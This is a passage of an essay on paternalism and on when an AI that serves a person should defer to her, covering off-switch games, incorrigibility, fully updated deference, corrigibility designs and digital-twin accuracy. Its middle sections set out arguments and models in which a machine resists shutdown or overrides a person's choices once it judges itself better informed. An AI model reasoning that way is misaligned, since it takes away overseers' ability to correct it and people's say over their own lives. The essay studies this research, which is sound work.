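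Conly's argument is strongest where people share a goal and keep failing to reach it. It less easily settles the case of the violinist, who has two conflicting goals. Conly also argues that human irrationality gives no group a claim to rule the rest, because everyone shares it, and she wants an elected government to make the paternalistic laws. A superintelligence would not share this irrationality, so that reason for keeping power in human hands would no longer apply.

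### What a planner would have to know

That people make mistakes does not show that anyone else can correct them. The economists Rizzo and Whitman (2009), in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism*, took this reply from Friedrich Hayek, who had argued that no central planner could gather the scattered knowledge that an economy uses. They list what officials would need to know before they could improve people's choices by those people's own standards:

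1. what each person truly prefers;
2. how large each of her biases is;
3. what she already does to control them, and how a policy would affect that;
4. how her biases interact, since one may offset another;
5. whether outside help would weaken her self-control elsewhere;
6. how all of this varies from person to person.

The third item is easy to overlook. Rizzo and Whitman describe a worker who tends to spend his wages on drink on the way home, so he takes a route that avoids the bar. An official who saw only the drinking would not know about the detour. If a new tax on drink led the worker to stop taking it, the tax might do him little good.

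Joel Waldfogel's study of gifts has been cited as evidence that outsiders choose badly. People got 10–18% more value per dollar from things they had bought for themselves than from things friends and relatives had given them. Only partners, and possibly grandparents, chose as well as the recipients did. A government department is unlikely to choose better than friends and relatives do.

This seems to conflict with the speed-date study, where an outsider's report was a better guide than a person's own impressions. But both results fit Mill's remark in the *Principles* that the presumption in favour of a person's judgment depends on actual experience, since most people have bought many sweaters but the students had never met the men. The violinist's choice is more like the speed date, because she has never lived without playing.

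Sunstein later answered that a planner "might" have more information than the people choosing. Rizzo and Whitman (2021) objected in *The unsolved Hayekian knowledge problem in behavioral economics* that a planner using his methods of gathering information would learn something about particular types of people in particular circumstances, but not enough to make rules for a varied population.

That is a good objection to a law that treats everyone alike, but more data would answer most of it. Someone could in principle discover how large a person's biases are, how she counters them and how she would probably respond to a policy. A system that knew this about each individual would not need one rule for everybody. Hayek complained that crediting the planner with all the relevant information assumes the problem away, and imagining a superintelligence does exactly that. His argument is therefore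 a reason to doubt that any actual system has this knowledge, but not an objection to a system that does.

The first item on the list is different. Rizzo and Whitman describe someone who prefers $100 in two years to $85 in one, but who changes his mind after a year and takes the $85. He behaves as though a year's delay reduces a sum's value by 10% when both dates are in the future, and by 20% when the earlier date is now. Economists who call this a failure of willpower usually treat the patient choice as the real one. But he would be consistent if he always discounted by either rate, and his behaviour does not show which is really his. Rizzo and Whitman assume for the sake of argument that he has true preferences, though they note evidence that people may not.

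### Whether there is a rational self to consult

Economists usually address this difficulty by asking what a person would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited reasoning power and perfect self-control. This imagined chooser is their version of the ideal adviser. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychology, and that psychologists have found no such agent.

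One of their examples is an experiment with coffee mugs. Students who could choose between a mug and a sum of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could leave with either a mug or money. Being handed a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but an economist can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

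Infante and colleagues then imagine Joe, who picks cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They give him a double called SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's self-control, and knows every published fact. SuperReasoner knows how the cake would affect his health and how much he would enjoy it. If these facts do not settle which is better for him, he will still feel drawn to whichever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. SuperReasoner's choices would therefore not reveal a stable preference hidden in Joe.

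They make the same point about risk with a puzzle from the economist Maurice Allais. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. These people also prefer a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. Holding both preferences is inconsistent with expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. The statistician Leonard Savage, who had defended the theory, found that he held both. He redescribed the gambles, thought again and reversed the second preference, feeling that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues reply that he might have reversed the first instead if he had reasoned differently.

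This matters for the violinist because the five-sixths threshold comes from the same theory. If she gives some risks more weight than their probabilities alone justify, she departs from the theory, but she may still have understood all the figures.

The objection has limits. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for identical electricity, because everyone agrees that a lower price is better. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, also defends the economists' method without an inner agent. He bases the method on whether a person's attitudes fit together, which he distinguishes from how well she reasons. That avoids the dubious psychology, but there is often more than one way to make conflicting attitudes fit together, as with the man and his two discount rates.

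More data would not answer this objection. Suppose the violinist would choose the milder treatment if her surgeon told her that 75 in 100 patients survive it and 90 in 100 survive surgery, but would choose surgery if he told her that 25 in 100 die with the milder treatment and 10 in 100 die with surgery. A superintelligence could predict both choices perfectly and still have no more reason to treat one than the other as what she really wants. It could show her both descriptions together and ask her to reconsider. Her answer might then settle the matter, but in Moran's terms she would be making up her mind rather than reporting a preference she already had.

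### AI choice engines

Sunstein has since proposed using AI to supply some of the knowledge that officials lack. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) describes "choice engines", AI systems that would help consumers who lack information or whose biases harm their future selves. Such a system could tailor its advice to each person, which would avoid much of the trouble with uniform rules. *Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2025) considers engines that the law might authorise or even require. Sunstein insists on a high degree of freedom of choice, though he allows that an engine might require people to take account of harm they cause others.

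Sunstein's latest paper on the subject, *Liberal AI* (2026), returns to Mill and Hayek, who based freedom of choice on what individuals know. He argues that choice engines can respect that freedom while correcting people's errors, but warns that self-interested designers might exploit the same errors and that the engines might manipulate their users. In *Brave New Nudge*, a critic at the Cosmos Institute sees a greater danger in an engine that works. The critic worries that AI disrupts the claim that the chooser knows best, even though she remains formally free to choose otherwise.

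Mill would not have objected to an engine that only recommends, because it is an adviser. It could estimate how much people like the violinist tend to exaggerate such losses, and describe the odds to her in several ways. She could still refuse the surgery. But one of Sunstein's reasons for leaving her free to refuse is that different people care about different things. That is a good reason to distrust a uniform rule, though it weakens as the engine learns what she cares about. *Liberal AI* also appeals to autonomy and dignity, which do not depend on how much the engine knows. In 2013, however, Sunstein suspected that some objections based on autonomy were a rough substitute for concern about welfare. If he still thinks so, a sufficiently accurate engine would leave him with much less reason to let her refuse.

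## When a machine should defer to a person: models from 2004

Sunstein asked how free people should remain when an AI advises them. Researchers in AI safety have studied the same problem by imagining a machine whose only aim is a person's good, and working out when it would serve her best by letting her decide. By assumption, this machine has the concern for her that Mill thought outsiders lacked, so any reason it has to defer must come from information she has and it doesn't, or from some value in her deciding for herself.

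### Acting on what people would want

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines that Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, meaning what he would choose if he knew the facts. Someone who knows where the diamond is and hands Fred box A has not helped him.

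Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on humanity's volition, roughly what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". This resembles an ideal adviser for the whole species. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agreed and leave the options open where they conflicted or it could not predict them.

Yudkowsky measured how far a volition lies from a person's present views by how hard it would be to explain to her. At a short distance, she would readily agree once she heard the explanation. At a medium distance, she would first need long education and argument. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thought that people helping one another should stay at a short distance, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, they should defer to him. His reasons were that people are bad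 at extrapolating one another's wishes and that they evolved a strong tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". These reasons are close to Mill's, but Yudkowsky did not think they applied to a machine. He wrote that "different precautions apply" to genies, and he denied that a genie would be helping Fred if it explained that his wish was dangerous and then granted it because he insisted.

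Yudkowsky's proposal therefore allows an AI to go against people's present wishes. The AI should give some weight to a person's present decision, but may override it if the person's future self would "predictably shriek in horror". Yudkowsky softened this by saying that the AI should be slow to act on what distant future selves want and quick to heed their warnings. If those selves would prize cheesecake for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying all of it. He soon came to see this rule as something people might choose later, not a necessary part of the original design.

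The asymmetry does little to protect the violinist. If the AI blocks the milder treatment, she is left with surgery or nothing, so heeding a warning against one treatment pushes her toward the other. Yudkowsky also guesses that humanity would want a small set of background rules that everyone could understand, rather than an AI that manages each person's life. Such rules would protect her more, because they would probably leave the choice of treatment to her.

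But that protection depends on what everyone's extrapolated wishes turn out to be. A correspondent objected that a majority could coerce individuals, and Yudkowsky conceded that this was possible. He refused to write in a bill of rights because he expected to get at least three out of ten rights wrong. He suggested that a "Last Judge" might inspect the predicted outcome and veto the whole project before it began. He also wrote that the AI would have no moral authority, and that someone who disagreed with it would have no duty to change her mind. But the AI could still change the world she lives in, so Estlund's question of what makes the expert boss would apply to it as much as to any human ruler.

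### Why an uncertain machine asks first

A veto before the machine starts doesn't help if the machine goes wrong later, and a machine with a goal to achieve has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) described conditions under which the machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone. In the paper's model, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action to a person and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

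Let *U* be what the action is worth to her, which may be negative. She knows *U*. The robot has only a probability for each possible value, but it wants whatever is best for her. Switching off is worth 0. The argument for waiting takes three steps:

1. If the robot acts at once, the result is worth the average of *U*. If it switches itself off, the result is worth 0.
2. If it waits and she chooses correctly, she allows the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative. The result is worth *U* or 0, whichever is larger.
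3. The average of the larger of two numbers is never below the average of either. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks that *U* could be positive or negative.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) repeats an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped to devise the game. A robot called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It considers every value of the booking to her between −40 and +60 equally likely. If Rob books without asking, the average result is 10. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she will agree, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking gains 8 because it avoids the bookings she would not want.

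The result holds only if Rob treats Alice's answer as evidence about what is good for her. If Rob were switched off by lightning, it would learn nothing about the hotel. Alice must also know what the booking is worth to her, which is a version of Mill's knowledge premise. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a well-meaning but uncertain outsider does best to defer if this premise is true, but their proof gives no reason to believe it.

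### When the person can be wrong

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also considered people who make mistakes. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch, because the car knows what it is supposed to do and the toddler can't judge well whether something has gone wrong. In general, a robot has more reason to defer when it is uncertain what the person wants, and less when the person is prone to error. A robot that is certain what the person wants should defer only if the person never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs the robot has and any pattern of human error.

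A simpler calculation, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the balance between acting and deferring shifts. A machine is considering replacing a person's choice with another. The change is worth +10 to her if the machine is right and −10 if it is wrong, and leaving her choice alone is worth 0. The machine is right with probability *p*. If it asks her, she gives the wrong answer with probability *e*, whichever answer is correct.

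If the machine acts without asking, the average result is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If it defers, she gains 10 when the change is good and she accepts it, and loses 10 when it is bad and she accepts it. The average is then 10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e*, which simplifies to 10*p* − 10*e*. Deferring beats acting only when *e* is below 1 − *p*, that is, when she is less likely to be wrong than the machine.

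Suppose she errs one time in five, so *e* = 0.2. The last column subtracts a loss of 3 whenever the machine decides for her.

| Chance the machine is right | Defer | Act without asking | Act, with a loss of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9 | 6 |
| 1.00 | 8 | 10 | 7 |

If the model leaves out the value a person loses when the machine chooses for her, the machine should defer when it is right 70% of the time and act when it is right 95% of the time. When the model includes that loss, the machine should defer in both cases, and even if it is never wrong. Better prediction alone therefore need not end deference, because choosing for herself may matter so much from the person's standpoint that the machine cannot make up for the loss by choosing well.

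The calculation assumes a loss of 3, and the result depends entirely on that figure. If the loss were 1, a machine that is never wrong should still act, since acting would be worth 9 and deferring 8. The loss could also come from something other than the standpoint claim, since any other harm from constraining her would have the same effect on the arithmetic. A fixed loss matters less as the stakes rise. If the change were worth +100 or −100, a machine that is never wrong would achieve 97 by acting and 80 by deferring, which is the difficulty Arneson raised about large benefits.

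Another version of the standpoint claim, that some of her ends are unsettled until she decides, affects *e* instead. Saying that she errs one time in five requires a standard of what is good for her that is independent of her answer. If her answer settles what is good for her, *e* is zero, and deferring scores higher whenever the machine is less than certain what she will say. If the machine is certain, the two options tie, because the model scores only how things turn out for her. Anyone who thinks the machine still needs her consent has to add a loss for acting without it, as with the loss of 3, or treat consent as a limit on what the machine may do, and this kind of model has no such limits.

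Neth shows that even a small rate of human error can end deference. Suppose Rob now thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and +90 to Alice. It is 90% confident that she would like it, and booking without asking is worth 40. Asking is worth 40.5 if her answers are always accurate, but less than 40 if they mislead Rob more than about 1.2% of the time. The threshold is so low because, on average, wrongly booking the hotel loses only 5, while wrongly passing it up loses 45. People misreport what they want for many reasons, including self-deception, so an error rate above 1.2% is easy to believe.

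Neth also distinguishes deferring to Alice from learning from her. If listening has no downside, Rob always has a reason to hear Alice's answer, at least if it reasons in the standard way. But it may still book the hotel after she refuses. This reverses Mill's arrangement, in which others may advise a person but she remains the final judge.

### A mistaken model of the person

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that, in the long run, a machine should ignore orders that are bad for the person who gives them. They compared a robot that follows every order with one that treats orders as evidence of what the person wants and acts on its best estimate. If the person sometimes gives bad orders and the robot's model of her is correct, the second robot does better. As it learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for her.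 The more mistakes she makes, the more it can eventually gain by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her.

The result changes when the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. In simulations, a robot with this gap in its model obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more and still did well. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few, and to make robots err on the side of obedience for now.

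A machine's model of the violinist might cover her survival, pain, income and mood but have no variable for what playing means to her. The machine would then treat her refusal of surgery as an error, and might take each further refusal as more evidence that she reasons badly. A human doctor can make the same mistake, but the machine would make it with more confidence if its model had predicted everything else about her well.

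As a safeguard, Milli and colleagues suggested that the robot obey the first several orders, check whether its model can explain them, and keep obeying if the model cannot. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that would pass this check and still do harm. The machine cannot tell a good action from a bad one, so it gives both the same label. It counts a successful prediction whenever the person chooses the good action, but performs the bad one when it takes over.

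Carey also gave a numerical example of the danger. In one game, a risky action is worth 2 to the person half the time and -50 the other half, while a safe action is worth 1. The machine has a 10% chance of containing an error that makes it count the loss as a gain. So in 5% of games it takes the risky action and she loses 50, which lowers her average result by 2.5. She can never gain more than 2, so she loses on average whatever she orders. Telling the machine to shut down does not help, because the faulty version is sure that she would benefit if it continued.

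If designers force the machine to obey a shutdown command, the person can order the safe action and switch the machine off if it disobeys. This arrangement is worth 0.9 on average, but the losses return if the machine can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should be small and simple enough to verify separately, and should work even if the machine is badly wrong about what is good for the person.

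A machine that misreads a person can also take away her control without any coding error. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, studied a robot helping someone build one of two shapes out of blocks. At one point, placing a block to the side is the only correct move for the shape she wants, but one of two correct moves for the other shape. The robot interprets her moves as if she were building alone. If it starts out more than two-thirds sure that she wants the other shape, it builds that shape whatever she does.

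The solution was to have the robot treat her moves as messages. Someone who wanted the other shape could have made a move that indicated it more clearly, so the robot infers from the sideways block that she wants the first shape. In games of this kind, this restores her control whatever the robot believes at the start. The violinist's case is only partly comparable, because the person in the game knows her goal for certain. Still, a system that treats a refusal as another symptom to explain, perhaps as fear of the operation, will respond differently from one that treats it as an answer to a question.

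### After the machine has learned enough

In the off-switch model, the machine defers because the person knows something it does not. *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article setting out the view of Yudkowsky and his institute, objects that a capable machine would do better to learn what the person knows and then stop deferring. If the machine can foresee this, it may resist being switched off even before it has finished learning. In an invented example, a machine that is right 70% of the time does no worse by deferring to a person who errs up to 30% of the time. That limit falls to 1% for a machine that is right 99% of the time, and to zero for one that is always right.

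*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the objection with an AI that thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, when in fact they want none of the three. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch. The AI can now rule out blue paperclips, but it still has to guess between the other two. Letting people switch it off and pursue their own goals may look better to the AI than guessing, but by its own standards it would do better still to refuse, find out which of the two is right and then make as many as possible.

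One possible remedy is to prevent the machine from inferring what people want from their behavior. The article objects that the machine would then also learn nothing from their attempt to switch it off, so it would have no reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged a related limit of their model, in which the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what is good for her. If the machine had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn from them and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, along with a machine that is suitably uncertain and a person whose decisions are informative. A superintelligence could easily fail the first condition, since it might learn about the violinist from her letters, her medical records and the experience of other musicians.

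Russell wrote in 2019 that the off switch is "really the core of the problem of control for intelligent systems". He wants machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences, and which start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from human behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) builds on the same principles. In a short exchange with Yudkowsky, which the 2022 article reports, Russell answered that a machine would in the end let people switch it off. He said it would start with weak assumptions about what they want and gradually converge on the answer. He also argued that a method for learning human values is real progress, just as a proven method for finding square roots is more useful than a guess at one root.

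Yudkowsky agreed that a method for learning human values would be simpler than a full list of them. But he replied that once the machine has finished learning, it will not let anyone stop it, even if it has learned the wrong values and is acting on them. He added that nobody will need to stop it if the values are right.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether the learning will succeed. *Updated deference is not a strong argument against the utility uncertainty approach to alignment* defends Russell's approach against the objection. In a comment on that post, Paul Christiano replies that uncertainty does not keep a machine correctable once it has all the evidence, so someone still has to design a learning procedure that reaches the right answer. Many researchers had hoped that making a machine correctable would spare them that task. Yudkowsky's objection seems right about a machine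 that has finished learning, but it does not rule out that a machine which is still unsure, and knows its model may be faulty, has reason to ask.

Even a machine that knew a person's values perfectly could learn from her, because she might know a fact about the world that it had missed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, studied cases in which each side has private information. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Running the wrong code crashes the computer if she has the old version, but does little harm if she has the new one.

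If the assistant always asks, the best average result is 1. It can average 1.75 by asking only when it has the new-system code and running the old-system code without asking. The user can then infer from the question which code it has, and she refuses if her system is old. The best plan has the assistant sometimes act without her approval, even though both want the same thing and she is perfectly rational.

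Garber and colleagues also proved that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision alone without making the result worse. This is the simplest argument for letting a superintelligence decide. If it knows everything the violinist knows and more, it never needs to ask her. But they also proved that if the machine can tell her everything it has observed, she can make the decision herself without making the result worse. A well-meaning machine would then have no efficiency reason to overrule her.

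That is a better argument for advice than Mill had, though it assumes a perfectly rational person who can take in all the evidence. The violinist could read a summary of what happened to former players, but she could not absorb everything a superintelligence had observed. Garber and colleagues found cases in which more modest improvements, either giving the person more information or allowing limited communication, made the machine defer less.

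### Building deference in

Some newer proposals do not rely on the machine's ignorance. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result applies only to an AI that is already trying to serve a person's interests, and that building such an AI is a difficult open problem. The paper offers a method for changing any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept corrections. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the machine a small set of separate aims, one of which concerns whether its off switch still works. It proves that these aims keep the machine correctable in a version of the game that Garber and colleagues studied.

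These designs resemble the loss of 3 in the invented example, because the machine's reason to defer no longer disappears as its predictions improve. The designers supply that reason themselves, so the mathematics shows what a machine would do if its designers had already decided that people should have the final say, not that people ought to have it. The drawback, which Milli and colleagues identified, is that a machine that always obeys must sometimes let people make bad choices it could have prevented. Even if the milder treatment gave the violinist only a 5% chance of surviving ten years, a machine with a strong enough commitment to deferring would accept her refusal of surgery.

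## How well machines know individual people: measurements from 2015

In the invented example of a machine deciding whether to defer to a person, the machine's best choice depended on whether it was right about that person 70%, 95% or 100% of the time. Researchers have measured how well real systems predict individual people, but mostly on tasks easier than knowing what is good for someone.

A machine might predict four different things about the violinist:

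1. her answers, such as what she would say if a questionnaire asked how much music matters to her;
2. her choices, such as which treatment she will pick;
3. her later satisfaction, such as whether she will be glad she had surgery;
4. what is good for her, such as which treatment is actually better for her.

A system could be good at some of these and bad at others. The violinist might say in a survey that nothing matters more than her health and then choose the milder treatment. She might be glad she had the surgery even if it was the worse option, because she will never experience the alternative. Only the fourth kind of accuracy is the *p* in the formula for the value of an override.

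### Personality and life outcomes

*Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Youyou, Kosinski and Stillwell, 2015) is a major source of the idea that computers know people better than their friends do. In the study, 86,220 volunteers filled in a 100-item personality questionnaire, and a computer model estimated the same traits from their Facebook likes. The model's estimates had a correlation of 0.56 with the questionnaire scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, compared with 0.49 for judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends. According to Stanford, where Kosinski worked, the model needed 10 likes to be more accurate than a colleague, 70 for a friend or roommate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse.

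The study tested how well a computer could predict people's answers. The researchers took each person's description of herself as correct, so any disagreement between her and the computer counted as the computer's error. The test therefore cannot show that a computer knows someone better than she knows herself. The friends were also at a disadvantage because they rated her on only 10 items.

Another of the study's results is a bigger problem for Mill's argument. The computer's judgments predicted outcomes such as drug use, political attitudes and physical health better than the human judges' did, and they predicted some outcomes better than people's own personality scores did. So the likes contained information about people's lives that their self-descriptions had missed. But personality scores capture only part of what people know about themselves. Asking a woman whether she takes drugs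 would normally be more reliable than predicting it from her likes, if she was willing to tell the truth.

Predicting what will happen to people is much harder. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) invited researchers to predict six outcomes for families in a long-running American study of children born around 2000. The best of 160 teams did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) gives the details for one outcome, school grades at age 15. The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child's life up to age nine, and the age-15 grades of 2,121 children to learn from. On a scale where 0 means guessing the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction, the best score was 0.19.

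To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. They divide the error of any prediction into two parts. Let *Y* be the outcome, *X* the recorded facts about a child and *f*(*X*) the prediction. The average squared error is then

E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E(*Y* | *X*))²].

The term with the variance is the irreducible error. Children with identical records still get different grades, and no model given only those records can predict the differences. The remaining term is the learning error, the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for children with that record. Better methods and more training cases can reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error.

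The interviews gave examples of the irreducible error. One girl's father died after the last childhood survey, her mother became depressed, and the girl's schoolwork collapsed. A boy got an average of 1.75 instead of the predicted 3.15 because he spent one term of online school in the basement, playing video games. A girl who did better than predicted had an elderly neighbour who got her ready for school each morning, which no survey had asked about. A survey could have recorded the neighbour's help, but not the father's death, which had not happened yet.

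Salganik and colleagues found that the error depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on the technique, though the teams' methods are now old and newer ones might do better. The finding matters for the violinist because her satisfaction in ten years will depend partly on events of the same kind, such as whether she finds a good teaching post or her marriage lasts.

### Simulated people

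Language models have made more ambitious predictions possible. Researchers give a model a lot of information about one person and tell it to respond as she would. They call the result a digital twin.

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered surveys and played five economic games for real money, deciding, for example, how much to share with a stranger. They repeated the surveys and games two weeks later, which showed how consistent they were. The current version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5 to simulate each participant, with the answers it has to predict removed from its material. In the table, a higher figure is better for survey answers and a lower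 one is better for traits and games.

| What the researchers predicted | Same guess for everyone | Demographics only | Interview and surveys | The person two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, % correct | 59.3 | 60.4 | 72.8 | 79.5 |
| Personality traits, average error on a 1–5 scale | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Choices in games, average error on a 0–1 scale | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

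The interviews and surveys raised the simulation's accuracy on survey questions about two-thirds of the way from that of a crude guess to the consistency of the person's own answers. The simulation's answers also matched hers more often than they matched those of a model that knew nothing about her, so it was simulating her in particular. Two hours of conversation and the surveys did not improve its predictions of choices with money at stake, where the simulated players stayed too close to whatever would earn the most. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how those values turn into behaviour when there are incentives.

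People usually quote a higher accuracy, about 85%, from the study's first version. That figure is the simulation's accuracy divided by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives the early ratios as 86% for simulations with interviews and surveys and 74% for simulations with demographics alone. On the current figures the best ratio is 92%, but giving the most common answer for everybody, which requires no knowledge of any individual, scores 75% on the same measure.

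Other researchers have found that machines know people less well. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes digital twins of more than 2,000 Americans, each built from a person's answers to over 500 questions. The twins were 72% accurate on questions held back for testing, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers when asked again. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues objected that nobody had compared these twins with simpler personas. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, ranging from attitudes towards hiring algorithms to willingness to share misinformation, and gave the twins the same questions.

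Peng and colleagues scored each twin by how close its answers came to the person's own, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748. Personas with only 14 demographic facts averaged 0.746, a model with no information about the person 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The twins did somewhat better than the demographic personas at predicting which people would answer higher or lower than others, with a correlation of about 0.20 against 0.145. Squaring 0.20 gives 0.04, so the twins accounted for about 4% of the differences between people.

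The two results conflict less than they seem to. The studies used different models and measures, and Park and colleagues mostly predicted survey answers from other survey answers and from interviews on similar subjects. They estimate that the interviews contained the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues often asked about things far from anything in the twins' material. Most people have also never answered a questionnaire about anything close to whether to have surgery that would end their career.

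Two papers from November 2026 report modest progress. Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026), in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, grouped each person's past answers by whether they concerned her background, how she makes decisions or how she evaluates things. In a test with 100 people, this raised accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, though only on two small models. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) describes models whose estimates of people's personalities, based on their writing, often stayed close to the population average. The clearest exception was GPT-4, which is now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of what the newest systems can do.

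The paper's warning about averages applies to any system, however new. If most people score near the middle of a scale, a model that always guesses the middle will have a low average error, and nearly all of its large errors will be about unusual people. Someone who would accept a 15-point drop in her chance of survival to keep playing the violin may well be unusual.

*Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring what is good for people. It describes a system that observes someone using a computer for several days and tries to infer her motives. If a student asks a chatbot to finish her homework, the system might infer that she wants to learn the subject but has taken on too much. Twelve participants let the system observe them for at least four days and then rated the actions it proposed. They judged that its proposals met their underlying needs better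 than a comparison system's proposals did, and were just as useful immediately.

This is a small study, but it shows that a machine can sometimes identify what a person needs when that differs from what they ask for. The participants still judged for themselves what they needed. Nobody checked whether they were right, and it is hard to see how anyone could have without a separate account of what was good for them.

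### When the patient cannot choose

Hospitals need predictions about individuals when a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia. In many countries, a relative must then decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates the factual question of what the patient would have chosen from the moral claim that doctors should act on the answer.

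Relatives are not very good at guessing what a patient would want. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz and colleagues, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, such as relatives, considered imagined medical crises. Each patient said what she would want, and the surrogate separately guessed her answer. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates were right 79% of the time about what patients would want in their current state of health, but only 58% of the time about what they would want if they had dementia.

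Surrogates the patient had chosen did no better than the next of kin. Discussing the patient's wishes beforehand also made no difference overall, though *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists individual studies in which it seemed to help. Mill's case against letting a devoted husband decide rested on the husband's lack of knowledge, and the review suggests that such husbands often know too little.

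Even the 68% figure may overstate how well surrogates know patients' wishes. In a study of stroke decisions, also titled *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, relatives correctly predicted 96% of patients' answers about whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted it, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, tested a rule of this kind. It assumed that a patient would want life-saving treatment if she had at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would refuse it otherwise. The rule took no account of who the patient was, and it was right in 78.5% of cases. Relatives, who had often known the patient for decades, were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These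 cases were easier than average.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their backgrounds, values and treatment wishes, and a statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. Critics objected that the predictor treats a patient as a member of a group and ignores her own reasons, so even an accurate prediction would not respect her autonomy.

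In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a version for individuals, a language model trained further on material by or about the patient. They answer the objections that followed in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026). Some critics doubted that language models are accurate enough for such decisions, or pointed out that rewording a question can change a model's answer. Earp and colleagues reply that wording sways people too, and that only experiments can show whether models or people err more. They also mention the 85% figure as a reason for optimism, but that figure is a ratio for survey answers, and the economic games probably resemble a real decision more closely.

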